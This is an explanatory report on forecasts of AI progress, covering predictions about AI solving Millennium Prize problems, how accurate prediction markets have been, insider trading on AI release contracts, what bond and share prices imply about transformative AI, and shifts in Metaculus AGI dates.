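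Cotra also listed tasks that she thought AI would still fail at the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After the Navier–Stokes proof in September, that prediction looks wrong, unless the standard also requires AI to choose the problem and write up the result. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides some evidence against such automation. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

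The uplift questions will be the hardest to settle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which staff estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast on average. It also cites a METR study that measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

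## The first Millennium Prize problem solved by AI

Most one-year questions for 2026 concerned benchmarks, revenue or the pace of work, but AI's most famous results that year came in pure mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven old problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved when OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

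The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can by showing that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster objects that OpenAI began only after hearing about his related project with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they released it, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

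On November 20 Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven problems. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the proof came from about six weeks of work with Anthropic's AI and that Alpöge proposed the initial strategy.

### What forecasters expected

The largest set of forecasts is in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The groups gave similar answers.

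Metaculus users answered several versions of the question. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) has no early deadline and covers only whether an AI or humans will solve the next problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about the date, and requires both an AI working alone and a peer-reviewed paper.

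Manifold's markets include *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*. The prediction-market tracker CoinRithm lists two more that allow any solver, human or AI. Kalshi's contract instead pays out when the Clay institute next awards a prize. Octagon AI (2026) reports the contract's prices.

| Date | Forecaster | Wording | Forecast |
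|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI will "solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030" | 31% |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, question by isinlor | "Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?" | 38% |
| April 2026 | Kalshi, via Octagon AI | "When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?" | 6% before 2027, 16% before 2028, 33% before 2030, 57% before 2035 |
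| May 2026 | Manifold | "solved by AI by the end of 2028" (the market closes at the end of 2027) | 27% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | AI "operating independently", with a peer-reviewed paper | Median December 2035, 26.5% before 2030 |
| June 2026 | Manifold, via CoinRithm | "some Millennium Prize Problem" solved, by anyone | 13% in 2026, 42% before 2028 |

None of these forecasts gave a 50% chance of a solution before 2030. Three months before OpenAI's announcement, Manifold traders gave a 13% chance that anyone would solve one of the problems in 2026. The LEAP experts' figures imply a 50% chance by about 2038, roughly 12 years earlier than the date in Grace's 2023 survey.

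Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were too pessimistic by a wider margin. In November 2025, the 21 Metaculus users who had forecast when anyone would prove it gave a median date of December 2059. In June 2026, Manifold traders gave AI a 42% chance of settling the hypothesis before 2035.

A few forecasts were bolder. By January 2025, 182 users had put the chance at 58% in Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which also counted solutions by humans. But in November 2025, 61 users forecasting the date of the next solution put the chance of one before October 2028 at 25%. Either opinion had shifted considerably in ten months, or the two questions had attracted different people.

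Forecasts from thinly traded markets also contradicted each other. In July 2025, traders gave a 31% chance to the years 2025 to 2029 in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and a 55% chance in Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose title differs only in capitalization. Each market had about 50 traders.

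The Metaculus median for an independent AI solution moved away from the eventual date. It was December 2033 in January 2025, August 2035 in August 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. In that time AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which if anything should have moved the median earlier. But only 14 to 20 people had live forecasts, so a few forecasters joining or leaving could account for the whole change.

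Forecasters were right to give AI little chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the earliest deadlines. Metaculus users gave a 0.8% chance in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a July 2025 deadline. Manifold traders gave 1% in a question with the same title and a deadline one day earlier.

### History as a guide

Many of LEAP's low forecasters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is

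1 − e^(−t/25),

which gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. For the two earlier dates, therefore, the experts were almost exactly where someone would be who knew the prize's history and nothing about AI. They may have got there by another route, since some expected rapid AI progress but thought the prize rules would delay recognition.

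A rate based on a single success is also very uncertain, and it depends on when the count begins. In Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, a user counted from when mathematicians first posed the problems, for a total of about 500 problem-years and one solution. With six problems left and seven years to go until 2030, that gives

6/500 × 7 = 8.4%.

Another user in the same discussion told a sceptic that Navier–Stokes looked as though it might be solved this decade. Unlike the base rate, that guess reflected the fact that some of the six problems were closer to a solution than others.

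### Dan Mayland and the two-year rule

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started with the question's fine print, which accounts for the jump from 2% to 40% in three years.

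Mayland took "solved" to mean that the Clay institute had recognised the solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) set out several steps:

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet the institute approves, publishes the solution.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. The institute judges that mathematicians generally accept it.
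4. The institute decides whether to appoint a committee, which must include at least two specialists in the field.
5. The committee reports, and the institute decides whether to award a prize.

The institute waits two years after publication before it recognises a solution. A journal would therefore have had to publish one by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey, for the institute to recognise it by the end of 2027. The institute would also have had to act almost as soon as the wait ended. It took seven years after publication to announce its decision on the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland therefore gave 2027 a probability close to zero and expected a good Brier score for that forecast.

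The 2% does not indicate that Mayland doubted AI. He interpreted recognition by 2030 as requiring publication by the end of 2028, so the 40% implies at least a 40% chance that a solution would be published by then. He also said he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

The median expert's 10% for 2027 is harder to interpret. It is much too high if "solved" means recognised, because a qualifying paper would have had to appear almost at once. If a correct proof is enough, the experts gave 10% to something that happened within 13 months. Some of LEAP's low forecasters cited the two-year rule and others didn't, so the median probably combines answers to two different questions. Mayland, who disagreed with the panel's 2030 medians of about 20% for both experts and superforecasters, similarly thought the rules might be holding those forecasts down, "and that could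 be fair".

How well these forecasts score depends as much on the Clay institute as on AI:

| Meaning of "solved" | Outcome for 2027, 2030 and 2040 | LEAP experts' Brier score | Mayland's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct proof exists | Yes, yes, yes | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| The institute recognises it between 2028 and 2030 | No, yes, yes | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| The institute recognises it between 2031 and 2040 | No, no, yes | 0.07 | 0.07 |

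The outcome in the third row is a real possibility, because recognition will come in 2033 or later if it takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture. The experts would then get an excellent score on a question about AI's mathematical ability, even though AI had that ability much sooner than most of them expected. Mayland does better than the experts in the first two cases and about equally well in the third, but this is only slight evidence that Mayland is the more skilled forecaster, because all three deadlines concern one event.

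Kalshi's traders seem to have paid less attention to the rules. In April 2026 nobody had published an accepted solution to any of the six open problems, so an award before 2028 was almost impossible unless the institute changed its procedure. The contract still cost 16 cents, after reaching 40 cents in February. A trader who saw the error could buy "no" for 86 cents and collect a dollar about 20 months later. That return of 16% is modest, which helps explain why nobody pushed the price to zero.

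### Hassabis's statement

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might need "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.

LEAP's high forecasters often treated this as strong, concrete evidence. Low forecasters mostly left it out of their written reasons or dismissed it as corporate publicity. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on the problems. Mayland considered Hassabis's statement the most important factor. He explained that no forecaster can know every field, so part of the job is to act as a "bullshit filter" and decide whose claims to believe. He was surprised that other panelists hadn't given the statement more weight, and suspected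 that some had never seen it.

Manifold traders were sceptical too. In March 2026, with about four months left in Hassabis's year and a half, they put the market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* at 13%. The market was about DeepMind's project with the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano.

Hassabis was right about the problem and off by only about two months on the date, but OpenAI solved it first. His statement was still useful evidence, because a forecaster who took it seriously would have learned that this problem was more likely to be solved than the others. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) acknowledges that specialists had made enough progress on fluid equations to raise hopes of a solution.

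Luck may have played a larger part in how OpenAI found its proof. The company had been training the model only since August 28. On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, its staff set the model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, and the staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told reporters. Outsiders could hardly have predicted the result a year ahead from one remark by a competitor, since even the people running the agents did not foresee it a week ahead.

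High forecasters also had better general arguments. They expected improved language models, working with proof-checking software and human mathematicians, to be enough, and thought mathematics suited AI because people can verify the answers. Low forecasters replied that an olympiad problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought AI would need "entirely new architectures". OpenAI's account describes a stronger model, thousands of copies exchanging messages, and tools for running code and reading stored web pages. It doesn't mention a new architecture, though the company has published little about how it built the model.

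### Where the questions stand

The last archived Manifold prices are from June 2026, so it is unclear how much traders moved these markets after the announcement. The resolution criteria are a better guide than these prices to what will happen next, and several questions may stay open for years.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has shown no sign of speeding up its evaluation. In September it wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and called the process "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, concedes that the rules were written when computer verification of proofs was far less developed. But the institute defends the slow process because it wants mathematicians to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct, whereas a Lean check establishes only correctness.

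The two-year wait begins when a qualifying outlet publishes the proof. If a journal publishes OpenAI's paper in 2027, the institute can't consider it before 2029. The institute may relax its rules on which outlets qualify when experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. If it accepted OpenAI's online release on that basis, the wait would end in September 2028, about the earliest that Kalshi's contract could pay out.

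OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. That may not prevent an award, because the institute takes no submissions and can choose a winner who doesn't want the money, as it did with Grigori Perelman, who declined the prize for the Poincaré conjecture. A dispute over credit could be a larger obstacle, since the rules allow the institute to withhold a prize if it can't decide who deserves it.

Questions about AI working alone also require a judgment about what people contributed. The criteria for Manifold's "before 2030" market let people design and prompt the system but not add mathematical insights. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, supplied the solution to the related fluid problem, and used a coding tool to pass the most useful ideas from one group to another. All those ideas came from the agents, so the proof probably qualifies, but a strict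 judge could disagree. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

| Question | Navier–Stokes proof | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AI solves or substantially assists | Should count once the institute recognises it | Should count once the institute recognises it |
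| Manifold: AI alone, before 2030 | Needs a peer-reviewed paper, then probably counts | Probably fails, because Alpöge supplied the initial strategy |
| Metaculus: independent AI | Needs a peer-reviewed paper and a ruling on independence | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Kalshi: next prize awarded | September 2028 at the earliest | November 2028 at the earliest |

The Manifold criteria accept either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay institute has officially approved, but the institute doesn't accept submissions. In the Manifold market that closes in 2027, a user had asked how to distinguish an AI solving a problem from a mathematician using a computer for one step. The creator answered that a correct reply to a simple prompt would count, but a computer search like the one used to prove the four-colour theorem would not. Another user objected that these examples gave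 no way to judge a new case. The examples don't settle whether the work of OpenAI's 10,000 agents counts, since OpenAI's staff kept revising the agents' prompts.

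## What betting and financial markets implied

Many of the prediction-market prices on the Millennium Prize problems came from a few dozen traders, often betting play money. Polymarket and Kalshi draw larger sums to AI questions that settle within weeks, such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month. Bond and share markets are far larger, but their prices depend on many things besides AI, so economists have to work out what those prices imply about AI.

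### What the contracts measure

In mid-June 2026, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 92% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month. According to Struct, that contract had attracted $1.95 million in trades. Polymarket usually settles such contracts by the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 10-point lead should win only

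1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 51.4%

of its comparisons with the runner-up, but the contract pays in full however small the lead is. A price of 92% is therefore a forecast of which company will be ahead, and it would be the same whether all the models were improving quickly or hardly at all.

Release-date contracts are mostly forecasts of a company's schedule. One Polymarket contract paid "yes" buyers only if Google released Gemini 3.0 to the general public on November 17, 2025. Google released it on November 18, so those buyers lost their stakes.

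Kalshi's contract on whether AI will solve a listed open problem is closer to a forecast of ability. The list comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* Open Problems, which began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A computer program can check each answer, which avoids the long wait for recognition that affects the Millennium markets. But the problems vary widely in difficulty. The mathematicians who contributed them guessed that the best-placed human would need one to four weeks of full-time work for the easiest and three to ten years for the hardest.

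A contract that pays if AI solves any one problem depends mainly on the easiest. Even if all 14 had the same 10% chance, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one solution would be

1 − 0.9¹⁴ = 77%.

If a single advance in AI would solve all of them or none, the chance would be only 10%.

### How accurate the prices have been

No published study appears to grade Polymarket, Kalshi or Manifold on AI questions alone. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, but it puts technology launches in an "Other" category with celebrity events and memes. That category contains 42.5% of Polymarket's markets.

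Polymarket and Kalshi have a good record on major elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives them average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.040 and 0.041 on 56 state and district contracts in the US presidential race, slightly better than The Economist's model (0.046) and FiveThirtyEight's (0.053). On 24 smaller district races, however, Kalshi did worse than FiveThirtyEight (0.241 against 0.192). An exchange's accuracy on its biggest contracts evidently doesn't carry over to all its others, and most AI contracts are small.

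Polymarket's contracts on when Google would release Gemini 3.0 Flash, a smaller and faster model, are an example of a good result. ChainCatcher recorded prices from the last days of November 2025, and Google released the model on December 17.

| Released by | Price of "yes" | Time left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30 | 1% | Under three days | No |
| December 15 | 9% | Just over two weeks | No |
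| December 31 | 91% | About a month | Yes |

The three contracts have an average Brier score of 0.005, which is excellent, but they all concerned one release. So they amount to a single forecast that Google had an 82% chance of releasing the model in the second half of December.

Market prices sometimes move only shortly before the event. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the price in a market on the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on August 3, 2025, four days before OpenAI released the model.

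### Small markets and distant payoffs

The Gemini 3.0 contract for November 17 had 448 traders and $497,000 in trades, or about $104 per transaction. This volume overstates how much forecasting took place, because some trades were made when the outcome was no longer in doubt. In the last 25 trades Struct lists, "yes" cost 0.1 cents and "no" at least 99.8 cents. One trader sold about $10,500 of "no" contracts at that stage, around 2% of the total volume.

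In a small market, one person can move the price cheaply. If only 5,000 "yes" contracts are for sale, spread evenly between 20 and 30 cents, a buyer can push the price to 30 cents for about $1,250. If buyers are equally scarce on the way down, someone who knows that the true chance is 20% can push the price back by staking $3,750 on "no". The average profit would be $250, and few people would research an AI question carefully for that amount.

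Contracts that pay years later have a further problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years, the event is 60% likely, and a safe investment earns 4% a year. A dollar in ten years is worth

1 / 1.04¹⁰ = 67.6 cents

today, so "yes" is worth 0.6 × 67.6 = 40.5 cents. It would be a mistake to read that price as a 40.5% chance. "No" is worth 0.4 × 67.6 = 27 cents, and since the two sides must together put up the full dollar, nobody will bet on "no" until "yes" costs at least 73 cents.

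A trader who knows the right probability has no reason to buy either side at prices between 40.5 and 73 cents. This gap is 32 cents wide whatever the probability is, and a wrong price inside it can last for years. The problem affects prices for AI milestones in the 2030s but not for the next model release, because over two weeks the gap is less than a fifth of a cent. An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on the money people stake.

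### Trading by insiders

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In the week before, a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. Four of them made over $13,000 in total, as Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

OpenAI later fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, says that the company revealed neither the person's name nor the trades. A Briefly article with the same headline adds that the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales used criteria such as account age, trading history and bet size, so an outsider who opened an account to bet on a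 public rumour could look much the same.

ChainCatcher saw signs of inside knowledge in an account that had staked $14,000 on Gemini 3.0 Flash being released between December 16 and 31. The model was released in that window, but market prices already implied an 82% chance that it would be, so it is hard to tell whether the account had inside knowledge.

US prosecutors have charged a Google software engineer. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential company information. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, also filed a civil case. According to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), Google said the employee had found the information in marketing material through a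 tool open to all its staff.

The reported charges concern bets on Google's search rankings, not AI, but Gizmodo reports that the same account had won over $150,000 by correctly betting on the launch day of Gemini 3.0.

Insiders can make prices more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says prediction markets have courted them for that reason. But a price made accurate by a leak is not evidence that the crowd can forecast AI. Insiders also discourage others from trading, since an outsider is likely to lose to someone who has seen the launch schedule. Insiders' advantage is mostly short-term, because an employee may know next week's launch date but not what AI will be able to do in several years.

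### The argument from interest rates

If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, interest rates should be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base this argument on the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation. Investors can observe it directly in government bonds whose payments rise with prices. A standard formula connects it to economic growth:

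r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, and γ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady. The discount rate ρ measures how much less they value the future than the present, partly because they may not live to see it.

Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. If people expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If they become certain of 10% growth, it rises to 11%. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the example of 30% growth, which gives a rate of 31%.

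Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In the formula, an extra 3% annual chance of extinction adds about three percentage points to ρ, and therefore to r. Fear of a disaster that some people would survive could instead lower rates, since people might save more to prepare for it.

Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth. Their evidence on extinction is less direct. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. That supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it doesn't show that bond markets respond to the risk of human extinction.

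At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%, up from below zero in March. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. They thought investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

Low rates are good evidence that investors were not certain of a boom, but weaker evidence that they thought one unlikely. Suppose they see a 25% chance of 10% growth and a 75% chance of 2% growth. Average expected growth is then 4%, which suggests a real interest rate of 5%. But a bond's payout is worth least to people in a boom, when they are already rich, so the boom has less effect on the bond's price than its probability suggests. With the same ρ and γ, the 30-year rate is

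1% − ln(0.75e^(−0.02 × 30) + 0.25e^(−0.10 × 30)) / 30 ≈ 3.9%.

The predicted rate is less than one percentage point above the rate with no chance of a boom. Even if growth in the boom were 30% a year, the rate would be only about 4.0%. The simple formula also predicted 3% for ordinary growth when the actual rate was 1.6%, so it is too inaccurate to detect a difference of one percentage point.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that bond prices weight outcomes in this way, but they calculate that Ajeya Cotra's published probabilities for transformative AI would still imply substantially higher interest rates than the market's.

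### Whose expectations set the rate?

The formula assumes everyone would share in the growth. If only a few people in Silicon Valley became rich, others would still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits across the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

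The economist Caleb Maresca has published models that reach opposite conclusions about interest rates, as Blockworks explains. In one, people compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise as high as 16%. In the other, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero because workers who can't invest in risky assets save desperately to protect their living standards. Expectations of rapid growth can therefore go with very high or very low rates, depending on who gains and who saves.

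### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so a more direct test is to see how rates move when investors get news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

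Bond yields fell around these dates. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. A fall in yields means bond prices rose, although MIT Sloan stated the reverse in its account of the first version, which covered only 15 releases.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds they tested, the chance of a result this extreme was about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% for a window of 30. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%.

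They then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus community's median date for general AI moved earlier around them (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress. For the shorter window, a result that strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

This is the opposite of what the formula predicts if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth. Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability, which is hard to believe for a period when AI improved so quickly.

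In October 2025, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) wrote that the bond market suggested investors were "unconvinced" that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth. Their 2026 version is more cautious, and discusses three ways in which yields could fall even if investors expect faster growth:

- Good news about AI enriches shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less and save more.
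- The gains go to wealthy households, which save a large share of them and so increase the demand for bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer.

The evidence counts somewhat against the last of these, because the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly change around the releases. The data are not enough to determine which of the others is right.

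Björkegren's results make the pattern even harder to interpret. He added "open" models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Yields did not clearly change across all the releases together. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, although that difference is central to Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 version.

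Both samples are small, and they overlap only partly. More than half of the 30 release dates in Andrews and Farboodi's study fell in 2025, so many of the periods they compared overlap one another. The studies offer some evidence that AI news moves bond prices, but they don't show whether investors expected fast or slow progress.

### Share prices

Shares in companies exposed to AI seem to outperform other shares when frontier models are released. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked US companies by how sensitive their shares had been to AI over the previous 13 weeks. In the three trading days around 29 frontier model releases, the most sensitive shares beat the least sensitive by about 1.1%, after adjusting for the overall market. For 36 releases by other developers, the difference was 0.3%. Andrews and Farboodi, however, found that neither the S&P 500 nor shares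 in Nvidia, whose chips several of the leading labs use, moved consistently around releases.

Progress in AI can even lower the share prices of companies that supply its hardware. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong new model. Investors worried that such models would reduce spending on AI hardware. Anyone using Nvidia's share price to measure AI progress would have wrongly concluded that the outlook had worsened.

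Faster growth does not always raise share prices in general, either. Suppose a company pays a dividend D that grows for ever at the same rate g as the economy. Using the earlier formula for r, its shares are worth

D / (r − g) = D / (ρ + (γ − 1)g).

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the shares are worth 100 times the dividend whether the economy grows by 2% or 10%. If γ is 2, the same increase in growth lowers their value from 33 times the dividend to 9 times, because the higher interest rate outweighs the larger future dividends. An AI supplier's shares can do better if its profits grow faster than the economy, so their price depends on how much of the gain from AI the supplier can keep as well as on how capable AI becomes.

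Some people may also buy AI shares as insurance. Chen (2026), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, wondered whether AI would take over his whole job and reasoned that technology shares would probably gain if it did. A worried employee might pay more for such shares than their expected profits justify, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. A high price could then reflect how much investors fear rapid AI progress, even if they think it unlikely.

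Companies' spending on data centres is another financial signal. Sarma and colleagues describe it as informed bets by people with their own money at stake. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this spending and industry forecasts to estimate expected economic growth. The estimate is high but very uncertain. But a company might also build data centres mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival.

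Share prices and spending plans can show that investors expect large AI sales, but not when AI will gain a particular ability. Large profits could come from hundreds of millions of people using today's chatbots or from a much smaller number of systems doing advanced research.

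## Dates given for general AI

Many forecasters give dates for AGI, but share prices and bond yields don't. None of the main AGI questions has resolved, so nobody can fully score these forecasts yet, but three partial tests are possible. The first is to check the early dates that have already passed. The second is to look for contradictions between a forecaster's answers to related questions. The third is to see whether a forecaster keeps moving a date in the same direction, which may mean they were slow to accept the evidence.

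### What expired dates and revisions can show

If a forecaster's median date for AGI passes without AGI, that is weak evidence of a mistake. The forecaster gave a 50% probability to later dates, so the Brier score for "AGI by then" is only 0.25. Someone who had given a 90% probability to AGI by that date would score 0.81.

Revisions can reveal more, because a rational forecaster should not expect a probability to move in a known direction. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance today but expects to say 40% next year. They already believe that the evidence supports a higher figure, so they should raise the forecast now. If p₀ is today's probability and p₁ is next year's, the rule is

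E(p₁) = p₀.

Next year's figure might be 50% or 10%, but the possibilities have to average 30%.

The rule is about the average revision, which can differ from the most likely one. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the first year passes without AGI, the chance of meeting the same deadline falls to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If AGI arrives in that year, the chance rises to 100%. The average is

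0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 100% = 65%,

so the forecaster has followed the rule, even though the revision is downward nine times out of ten. The median wait in this example is always about 6.6 years, which means that the median date moves one year later for every year without AGI.

Repeated revisions towards earlier dates can also be consistent with good forecasting. If a forecaster expects steady progress but sees a small chance of a long stall, each year without a stall moves the forecast date slightly earlier.

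If each revision were independent and equally likely to move the date earlier or later, five in a row would go the same way one time in 16. Such a run is a reason to suspect bias, but it isn't proof. Several groups revising their dates in the same direction at once adds little evidence, since they are often reacting to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT.

### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to do several things that most college graduates find easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the examples of solving SAT mathematics problems from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

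Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder requirements. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of Metaculus pages, the system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), do well on MMLU and a programming benchmark, and have robotic skills, including the ability to assemble a model car.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weak" AGI | Median for "general" AGI |
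|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In October 2026, both questions were open and Metaculus still showed the July values. The median date forecast in 2023 for weak AGI has passed, and the one forecast in December 2024 is December 11, 2026. The criteria may explain some of the delay, because they include playing a video game from 1984, and a lab has little to gain from testing its newest model on it.

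The median forecast for weak AGI moved almost 17 years closer in about a year, between 2022 and 2023. A crowd that had weighed the evidence properly would rarely change its forecast so much so quickly, which suggests that its earlier dates were too late. The date it gave in 2023 then turned out to be too early.

From December 2024 to June 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI stayed about two years away, moving from December 2026 to June 2028. The median moves the same way in the example with a constant yearly chance, so the shift could be rational. It would also move this way if users simply felt that weak AGI was about two years off, the habit Alexander suspected in the researcher surveys.

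The median forecast for general AI moved three years later during 2025, even though AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad that summer. By July 2026 it had moved most of the way back. The middle 50% of the forecast widened from 11.5 years to almost 17 and then narrowed to 8.5. An author at the AI Futures Project, discussing the project's own forecasts, explains that uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence arrives, but can grow when progress looks slower because the probability is then spread over more years.

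### Researchers and the XPT

Grace's surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and, separately, about the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues compare the last two surveys, and the 2016 survey completes the series:

| Survey | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

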